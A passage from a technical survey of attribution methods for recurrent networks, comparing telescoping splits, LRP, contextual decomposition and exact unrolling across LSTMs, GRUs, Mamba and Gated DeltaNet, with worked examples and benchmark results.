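| Contextual decomposition | −0.56 | −0.6 | −1.16 |

The naive split gets both signs wrong because the running output after the first number is −0.7. The gate-weighted split assigns everything to the later number because the forget gate is 0 when the network reads that number. The earlier number affects the final output only through the candidate, and LRP can trace it there. This calculation shows that a network can subtract perfectly while both telescoping methods fail. It can't replace the missing experiment, because a trained network might subtract in another way, in which case the splits could do better.

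Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are close to 0 or 1, where its method of dividing them among their inputs becomes inaccurate. It may also fail because it treats the later number's effect on the earlier number, through the forget gate, as an interaction. In the example, the later number closes that gate, but contextual decomposition still assigns the earlier number 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.63, which the network has erased, and adds only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for its effect through the candidate. The total of −0.56 has the wrong sign, which would fit the negative correlation that Arras and colleagues found for the earlier number. That correlation varied widely across their 50 networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points.

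Arras and colleagues consider success on this task necessary for a trustworthy method but not sufficient, and their test on real sentences supports the second claim. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 Treebank sentences, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the loss of accuracy. On a scale where removing words at random scores 0 and removing them in order of their measured deletion effects scores 100, LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and Gradient × Input 66. Gradient × Input probably did better at arithmetic because addition and subtraction are linear, so the slope of the output gives each number's exact contribution. Contextual decomposition did well on the sentences despite failing at subtraction, perhaps because a method can rank words usefully without giving them correct values.

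### Networks built by hand

Even when the correct answer is known, how a trained network reaches it may be unclear. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand. One network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its gates are all practically 1, and it adds 0.46 to a single memory cell for each "a" and subtracts 0.46 for each "b". The two letters should therefore get scores of roughly equal size and opposite sign.

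Hao tested LRP and four other methods, none of them telescoping, but we can easily calculate the telescoping shares for this network. Because the forget and output gates are 1, the naive split, the cell decomposition and REAT all give the same result. For the string "aabbb", the scores for the answer "more a's" are:

| | a | a | b | b | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 | |
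| Telescoping methods | 0.43 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The telescoping methods get every sign right, and the sizes differ only because of the final tanh. LRP gives no credit to the first four letters, because they bring the cell state back to 0. Its proportional division gives no credit to a part with a value of 0, so none passes back to earlier letters. Hao found such blank scores in 99.8% of test strings when the gates were almost exactly 1. Lowering the gates to 0.982 reduced this to 0.2%, but the network then got only 90.1% of its answers right. LRP's success at subtraction thus doesn't extend to all simple networks.

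In another task, the network must detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as "a" and later "b". Hao built two LSTMs that always give the same answers. One keeps counts in its memory cells. The other clears its cells at every step and carries information forward only through the old hidden state's effect on the next step. To compare methods, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no target pair remained. Deleting letters always leaves a valid string, so the test avoids the problem of broken grammar.

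On the counting network, Integrated Gradients required deleting 47.5% of each string on average, close to the minimum possible of 42.7%. On the network that clears its cells, it required 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for random deletion. LRP required 64.3% on the counting network and 96.0% on the second network, because there it gave credit only to the last letter.

The gate-weighted split would have the same problem there, since a forget gate of 0 removes every earlier write. For the string "acbb", it would give all the credit to the final "b", although the network had already found its pair one letter earlier. The naive split would credit the first "b", which is where the network detects the pair. Neither split would credit the "a", which the pair also requires. Hao points out that we usually don't know what kind of computation a trained network performs, so we can't tell in advance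 whether an attribution method suits it.

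## Recurrent models in which the split is exact

Some recurrent designs prevent old content from entering a new write. At each step, they compute both the carried fraction and the write from the current input alone:

```
h_t = α(x_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + w(x_t)
```

α and w can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as neither uses h_{t−1}. Unrolling this update gives the same terms as the gate-weighted split, W_c ( w(x_t) ⊙ P_t ), except that each write now contains only its own word's content. A word's share still depends on the words after it, through P_t, but no longer on the words before it. The pure accumulator is the special case where α is always 1.

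In such a network, we can also calculate deletion effects without running the network again. Leaving out word t removes its write and stops it from shrinking the earlier content. Nothing else changes, because no other step's gate or write depended on it:

```
deletion effect of word t = W_c ( w(x_t) ⊙ P_t )                      its gate-weighted share
                          − W_c ( (1 − α(x_t)) ⊙ h_{t−1} ⊙ P_t )      earlier content lost because of it
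```

In the GRU example "fun but tedious", we got deletion effects of 0.04, −0.36 and −0.34 only by holding the gates and candidates of the other steps fixed. In a network that meets the condition, these values would be the true effects of leaving out each word. The gate-weighted shares would still be 0.04, 0 and −0.30, so even an exact split assigns nothing to "but" for the forgetting it causes.

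The same condition makes training faster. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) uses an algorithm called a parallel scan, which can compute all the states together if every carried fraction and write is known in advance. In an ordinary GRU they aren't, because they depend on earlier states. The paper therefore removes the old state from the GRU's gates and candidate, drops the tanh, and calls the result minGRU. These changes were meant to speed up training, but they also make the state unroll exactly.

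### Early linear designs

*Input Switched Affine Networks* had already proposed a network of this kind in order to make predictions easier to explain. It processes text one character at a time, and each character has its own matrix and bias:

```
h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t−1} + b_{x_t}
share of character s in the logits at step t = W_out W_{x_t} … W_{x_{s+1}} b_{x_s}
```

The model has no gates and no tanh. It multiplies the previous state by a full matrix, which can mix the state's dimensions as well as shrink them. The output bias and the learned starting state get separate terms in the split.

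In one example, the network has read "annual reve" and must predict the next letter. The shares of the letters in "reve" alone favor "r", as in "reverse". Adding the shares of "annual" changes the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". The shares of the letters in "reve" are the same whatever comes before them, so the change comes from "annual".

On Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to an alphabet of 27 characters, this network matched the standard designs when it had about 1.3 million parameters. It scored 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.59 for the LSTM and the GRU. With 80,000 parameters, it did worse than the LSTM, scoring 1.92 bits against 1.85. On the larger and more varied Billion Word Benchmark, it scored 1.36 bits with 41 million parameters, while an LSTM with 44 million scored 1.1. Using a separate matrix for every input also becomes impractical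 for large vocabularies. When the inputs were pairs of characters, the network scored 3.55 bits per pair, compared with 3.4 for the LSTM.

A linear network with the same matrix for every character needed 3.1 bits, only slightly better than the 3.3 of Naive Bayes, which treats each character as separate evidence. Most of the network's ability therefore comes from how later characters transform earlier content. The exact formula includes these transformations but credits the result to the earlier character.

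Levy and colleagues reached a similar design by simplifying the LSTM. The version described earlier, whose candidate ignores the old state, doesn't meet the condition because its gates still use that state. A further version also computes the gates from the current word:

| Test | LSTM | Input-only candidate | Input-only candidate and gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, medium network (perplexity, lower is better) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
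| Language modeling, large network (perplexity, lower is better) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 82.9 |
| Question answering, BiDAF system (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| Question answering, DrQA system (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Parsing (labeled attachment score) | 88.05 | 88.49 | 87.96 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 36.98 |

The last version loses little on most tests, even though the training settings had been tuned for ordinary LSTMs. The clearest loss is in the large language model. In this version, the cell state unrolls exactly, but the hidden state passes through a tanh, so dividing the logit among the words requires a rule for the tanh.

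These results show that a network can perform similarly without recurrent gates and candidates. But an ordinary LSTM may still use its recurrent connections, so we can't explain an existing LSTM by assuming that its gates and candidates depend only on the current word. We could instead train the simpler network and explain that one, if it is accurate enough.

### Unrolling a Mamba layer

Mamba applies the condition inside each of its many layers. In a simplified form, one channel of a layer works as follows:

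```
h_t = exp(−a Δ_t) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t      state
y_t = C_t · h_t + D u_t                      output
```

Here u_t is the input to the recurrence at position t, and a and D are learned constants, with a above 0. The layer computes the step size Δ_t, the write coefficients B_t and the read coefficients C_t from the current position. Since Δ_t is always positive, the carried fraction exp(−a Δ_t) lies between 0 and 1. Unrolling the state gives:

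```
P_t = exp(−a Δ_{t+1}) × … × exp(−a Δ_T) = exp( −a (Δ_{t+1} + … + Δ_T) )
contribution of position t to y_T, through the state = C_T · ( P_t Δ_t B_t u_t )
```

For example, if a is 1 and the two later step sizes are 0.1 and 2.3, the carried fractions are 0.90 and 0.10, and about 9% of the write remains. Trędowicz and colleagues derive this formula for the video classifier in *READ*. They cite REAT and say it doesn't transfer directly to Mamba, but their formula, like REAT's, multiplies a write by all later carried fractions.

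The step size Δ_t works similarly to the GRU's update gate. A large Δ_t strengthens the write and erases more of the old state. If B_t u_t is zero, the position only erases old state, and its contribution under the formula is zero.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) applies the same unrolling to Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent designs. This produces a table of weights from each position to every later one. Researchers call these weights implicit attention because they resemble the attention weights a transformer computes explicitly.

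### What remains inexact

In a Mamba layer, a short convolution before the recurrence mixes each position with a few earlier ones. In the video classifier that Trędowicz and colleagues studied, this convolution covers four positions, and on average only 32% of its weight falls on the current one. A write at one position therefore also contains content from earlier positions.

The convolution is linear, so we could divide its output exactly. In the first version of Mamba, however, that output then passes through SiLU, a nonlinear function that multiplies a number by its logistic value. Applying SiLU to the sum of two pieces of 1 gives 1.76, but applying it to each piece separately gives 0.73 twice, for a total of 1.46. An exact division therefore needs an extra rule, as it does with the tanh.

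After the recurrence, the layer multiplies its output by a gate, and the network rescales vectors to control their size. The unified formulation represents these operations as matrices whose entries depend on the data. The layer is linear if we hold those entries fixed, which is the same assumption as holding an LSTM's gates fixed.

Stacking layers causes a more serious problem. *SDG* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gates in current designs don't use their own layer's memory, but they are computed from vectors that may already contain context from earlier layers. The exactness condition therefore holds for a layer's inputs, not for the original words.

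Suppose a first layer combines "not" and "dislike" at the position of "dislike", and a second layer writes the resulting positive content to its state. An exact split of the second layer assigns this content to the position of "dislike", although it also came from "not". Old content enters a new write through the candidate in a GRU, and can enter through the layer below in a stack of Mamba layers.

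### Tracing contributions through the layers

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits a Mamba layer's output at one position into one vector for each contributing position. It applies SiLU separately to each piece of the convolution, an approximation that had the smallest error of those tried. Mamba-2 layers also rescale their output, and *LATIM* treats that scale as fixed. A contribution's score can be the length of its vector, a measure based on the vector's distance from the full output, or the vector's projection on the output weights.

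To test the scores, they trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good explanation of each copied token should point to the original token or one of its neighbors. Average precision is higher when the correct positions rank first:

| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LaTIM, length of the vector | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, effect on distance to the output | 0.47 | 0.71 |
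| LaTIM, projection on output weights | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Implicit attention weights alone | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | |

The large improvement for Mamba-2 shows that a contribution depends on the vector being multiplied as well as on the weight. But Pitorro and Treviso took their heat maps from the layer where they had already observed the copying, the third in Mamba-2 and the fourth in Mamba-1. Explaining a prediction normally requires following contributions through all the layers, without knowing which one matters.

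Their translation tests suggest that this is much harder. For a small Mamba-1 model translating German into English, vector lengths from the best layer had an alignment error of 0.46 against word pairs that people had matched. A version of LaTIM that combined all the layers had an error of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for MambaLRP. Human alignments show which words correspond, but a model may also use other words to choose a translation.

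Pitorro and Treviso also retrained a Mamba-2 model without SiLU, which made the split within each layer exact. Translation quality fell only from 83.4 to 83.3 on a standard scale, and the alignment error fell from 0.47 to 0.46. The SiLU approximation was therefore probably not the main limit on the quality of these explanations.

### From an exact state to a class score

*READ*, by Trędowicz and colleagues, explains a video classifier's answer more directly, in a single forward pass. The classifier, VideoMamba, divides each frame into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra class token collects the evidence for the answer. Each block scans the tokens in both directions, and the backward scan ends at the class token.

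READ unrolls only the state at that final position, so it needs only one row of the table of weights between tokens. For a 16-frame video, which has 3,137 tokens, storing the full table for every channel would take 56 GB for one block and 1.3 TB for the whole network. READ's most memory-efficient version adds 0.06 GB to the memory of an ordinary forward pass.

The next step is to convert each piece of the state into a share of the logit. The classifier divides its final vector by the vector's length before applying the class weights. Projecting the pieces on those weights gives shares that add up to the logit, but it wrongly credits pieces that only lengthen the vector. It can also miss a piece that matters. For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the class weights are (1, 0), the vector's length is 5 and the logit is 0.6. A piece of (0, 1) gets a share of 0. Without it, the vector would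 be (3, 3) and the logit 0.71, so the piece lowered the logit by 0.11.

A gradient at the final vector would account for this rescaling, but only for small changes. In VideoMamba, a typical block changes the vector by 24% of its length, and the first block by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore apply the idea of Integrated Gradients to one block at a time, averaging the gradient along the straight path from the vector before the block to the vector after it. Each block's whole update then gets a share equal to the change it makes in the logit, so the shares telescope over blocks as the naive split's shares do over words.

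They compared the directions by adding and removing parts of each video in order of importance. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so a higher score means a better ranking. On Kinetics-400, a set of human action videos, the averaged gradient scored 0.452 and the class weights 0.414. On Something-Something v2, which shows people handling objects, they scored 0.390 and 0.373. The class weights were slightly better only for ranking whole frames on Something-Something v2, scoring 0.156 against 0.154.

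The final READ maps do not split the logit exactly. READ counts a block's direct effect on the final vector but doesn't trace how later blocks transform that block's output. It also keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and reduces the scores of patches where contributions cancel. These adjustments remove completeness. They improved all three kinds of ranking on Kinetics-400 but lowered the score for ranking frames on Something-Something v2 from 0.174 to 0.154.

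On the middle of the three sizes of VideoMamba that they tested, READ and MambaLRP scored as follows. COIN contains instructional videos:

| What the method ranks | Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |
| Whole frames | MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| Patches within each frame | READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
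| Patches within each frame | MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| Patches across the whole video | READ | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| Patches across the whole video | MambaLRP | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |

MambaLRP did better in seven of the nine comparisons, possibly because following credit backward through every block helps more than splitting each block's state exactly. READ was better at ranking frames on Kinetics-400 and COIN. It also had a modest advantage in a separate test on 300 COIN videos. In 53–59% of cases, depending on model size, its highest-scoring frame fell within the step that people had marked, compared with 47–50% for MambaLRP and 44–52% for random scores.

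An experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues also raises the question of credit for gates. They processed one video while replacing some of the network's internal values with those from another video. When they replaced only the output gates, the network predicted the other video's class for 88% of pairs on Something-Something v2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they instead replaced the step sizes and the read and write coefficients, the percentages were 2% and 0%.

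They regard this as support for READ because its formula includes the output gate's value. But the formula treats that value as a constant and gives no token credit for setting it. If the output gates largely determine the class, READ can show which content passed through them but not which tokens opened them. The experiment used 40 pairs of videos per dataset and one architecture, so we don't know how common this is.

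### Positions that receive high weights in every text

Implicit attention can also favor a position for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the token there. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined Falcon-Mamba-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*. In the early layers, the weights were spread fairly evenly over the text. They became more concentrated on the first token with depth, and in the last layers that token dominated nearly all the others.

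We might expect the opposite, since the first token's write passes through the most decay. Its weight at a later position is a product of three factors:

```
weight of position j at position t = match(x_t, x_j) × Δ_j × exp( −a (Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_t) )
```

The match is a learned comparison of the two vectors and can be negative. The last factor is never larger for an earlier position than for a later one, so the first token's high weight must come from a strong match or a large step size.

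This doesn't mean the first word supplied most of the evidence for the prediction, because the weight multiplies a vector whose effect on a logit depends on the rest of the network. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token in every layer, so two texts with the same opening token have the same vector there. A large contribution from that position may therefore work more like a bias than like evidence about a particular text.

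Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the vectors converge with depth toward the first token's vector or its negative from almost all starting points. If the vectors at two positions are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the layer's output, so we can't tell from the weights which position was the source. The proof treats depth as continuous and places strong restrictions on the parameters, so it may not describe Falcon-Mamba closely. They measured concentration on a sample of 200 of the model's 4,096 channels in each layer.

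In VideoMamba, the first frame is favored for a different reason. The backward scan processes it just before the class token, so its content decays least. MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of 300 Kinetics-400 videos and READ did so in 28%, compared with 6% by chance. To check whether this depended on the videos, Trędowicz and colleagues ran the methods on pure noise. With the Something-Something v2 model, MambaLRP's scores still fell from the first frame to the last (correlation −0.72), while READ's showed almost no trend.

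READ divides each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much any content from that frame could reach the classifier. This makes it easier to see what was distinctive about a video. But content that decays less can have more influence on the prediction, so some preference for the first frame may accurately reflect how the network works.

### Gated DeltaNet and matrix-valued forgetting

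Mamba forgets by shrinking its state. Gated DeltaNet can also erase one stored item and leave others in place. Its state is a matrix S_t that stores values under keys, and a query retrieves them. All of these are vectors that the layer computes from the current token. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, give the update as:

```
S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ
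o_t = S_tᵀ q_t
```

Here k_t is the key, v_t the value, q_t the query and I the identity matrix. The decay α_t shrinks the whole memory. The write gate β_t controls how much of the current key's old value the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes.

For example, suppose the memory holds the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). A new token has the key (1, 0), the value 5, a decay of 0.9 and a write gate of 1. The 5 replaces the 2, while the 3 only shrinks to 2.7.

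The layer needs the old state to erase a value, but the condition for an exact split still holds. The token determines α_t, β_t and k_t, and the update multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends only on these:

```
A_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)
S_T = Σ_{t=1..T} A_T … A_{t+1} ( β_t k_t v_tᵀ )
```

The carried fraction is now the matrix A_t, and the order of multiplication matters. In the example, unrolling assigns 0 to the old value of 2, 2.7 to the old value of 3, and 5 to the new value. The naive split would instead attribute the loss of old content to the new token, giving it increments of 3 under the first key and −0.3 under the second.

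Several designs fit the same formula:

| Design | Multiplies the old state by | Write |
|---|---|---|
| minGRU | u_t, one number per dimension | (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t |
| Input switched affine network | W_x, one matrix per character | b_x |
| Mamba-2 | α_t, one number | k_t v_tᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | β_t k_t v_tᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) | β_t k_t v_tᵀ |

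Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay for each key dimension, written Diag(α_t). Gated DeltaNet-2 also uses separate gates for erasing and writing. Both changes give the layer finer control over its memory without making the gates depend on that memory.

When A_t is a matrix, later tokens can change the direction of earlier content as well as shrink it. Suppose that an earlier token wrote 1 under the key (1, 0). A later token has the key (0.6, 0.8), a decay of 1 and a write gate of 1. Multiplying the old content by A_t changes it from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). A query of (0, 1) would have retrieved 0 from that content before this step but retrieves −0.48 after it. The later token has given the earlier one a negative share. A heat map would show that share at the earlier token but wouldn't show that the later token caused it.

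### Giving gates a share in Gated DeltaNet

*DeltaTrace* can also give credit to the later token. It compares a language model's log-probability for the same fixed response in two runs, one with the original prompt and one with end-of-sequence markers in place of the tokens under study. It then divides the difference among those tokens.

Ordinary gradients can't generally account for this difference, because the change between the runs is large and the network is nonlinear. The method therefore replaces each gradient with a secant slope, the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. If an input goes from 0 to 2 and its tanh goes from 0 to 0.96, the slope is 0.48. The method multiplies these slopes backward from the response to the input tokens. The contributions then sum to the measured difference.

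At a product, both factors can change between the runs. For example, "fun" might give the state a value of 0.8 in the original run and 0 in the masked run. "But" might set the decay to 0.1 originally, compared with 0.9 when it is masked. The product is 0.08 in the original run and 0 in the masked run. Averaging over the two orders of change gives:

```
credit for the state:    average decay × change in state = 0.5 × 0.8          =  0.40
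credit for the decay:    average state × change in decay = 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.9)  = −0.32

total     0.08
```

Credit for the decay goes to the token vector that produced it, so "but" gets a negative share for closing the gate. In Gated DeltaNet, *DeltaTrace* similarly assigns credit to the values, keys, queries, decays and write gates. It calculates the whole sequence of memory updates twice, once for each of two orders of change, and averages the results.

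The gate's value in the masked run serves as the missing baseline. The choice of mask still affects the answer, because a different mask might produce a different decay. A prompt full of end-of-sequence markers may also be unlike anything the model normally processes.

*DeltaTrace* includes tests on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that combines attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. It compares its method with FlashTrace, a method for explaining long responses. When tokens were masked in the order of importance each method gave them, the response's score fell faster with *DeltaTrace*'s order on 9 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, the area under the curve was 0.264 for *DeltaTrace* and 0.378 for FlashTrace (lower is better). FlashTrace did better on a task that required retrieving eight items at once, scoring 0.370 to *DeltaTrace*'s 0.403.

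*DeltaTrace* also tests whether each method can find all the supporting facts for a question while selecting at most 30% of the text. Across 48 questions, its own method succeeded on 95.8% and FlashTrace on 58.3%. These results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of giving gates credit, because the model also contains attention layers and the two methods differ in other ways.

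### Gates that depend on memory again

Future designs may not meet the condition for an exact split. Deng and colleagues argue that a gate could control memory better if it depended on that memory. They add such a gate to several recurrent designs, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3. The gate acts after every 64 tokens and depends on how the layer's memory changed during them. Adding it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.10 to 0.58 in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

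The change in memory can depend on what the memory already held, so an earlier word can now affect a later gate within the same layer. The unrolled terms still sum to the state, but deleting a word may change how much of the other words' content remains in the state.

Deng and colleagues also tested a version of the gate that depends only on what the latest 64 tokens would have written to an empty memory. This version preserves exact unrolling because earlier memory has no effect on the gate. On Gated DeltaNet, it raised average accuracy on three long-text retrieval tests from 49.6% to 55.0%, while the memory-dependent version reached 55.7%. On a broader set of long-text tasks, the two versions scored 11.1 and 10.9, compared with 10.4 without the extra gate. In this experiment, most of the improvement didn't require the gate to depend on earlier memory.
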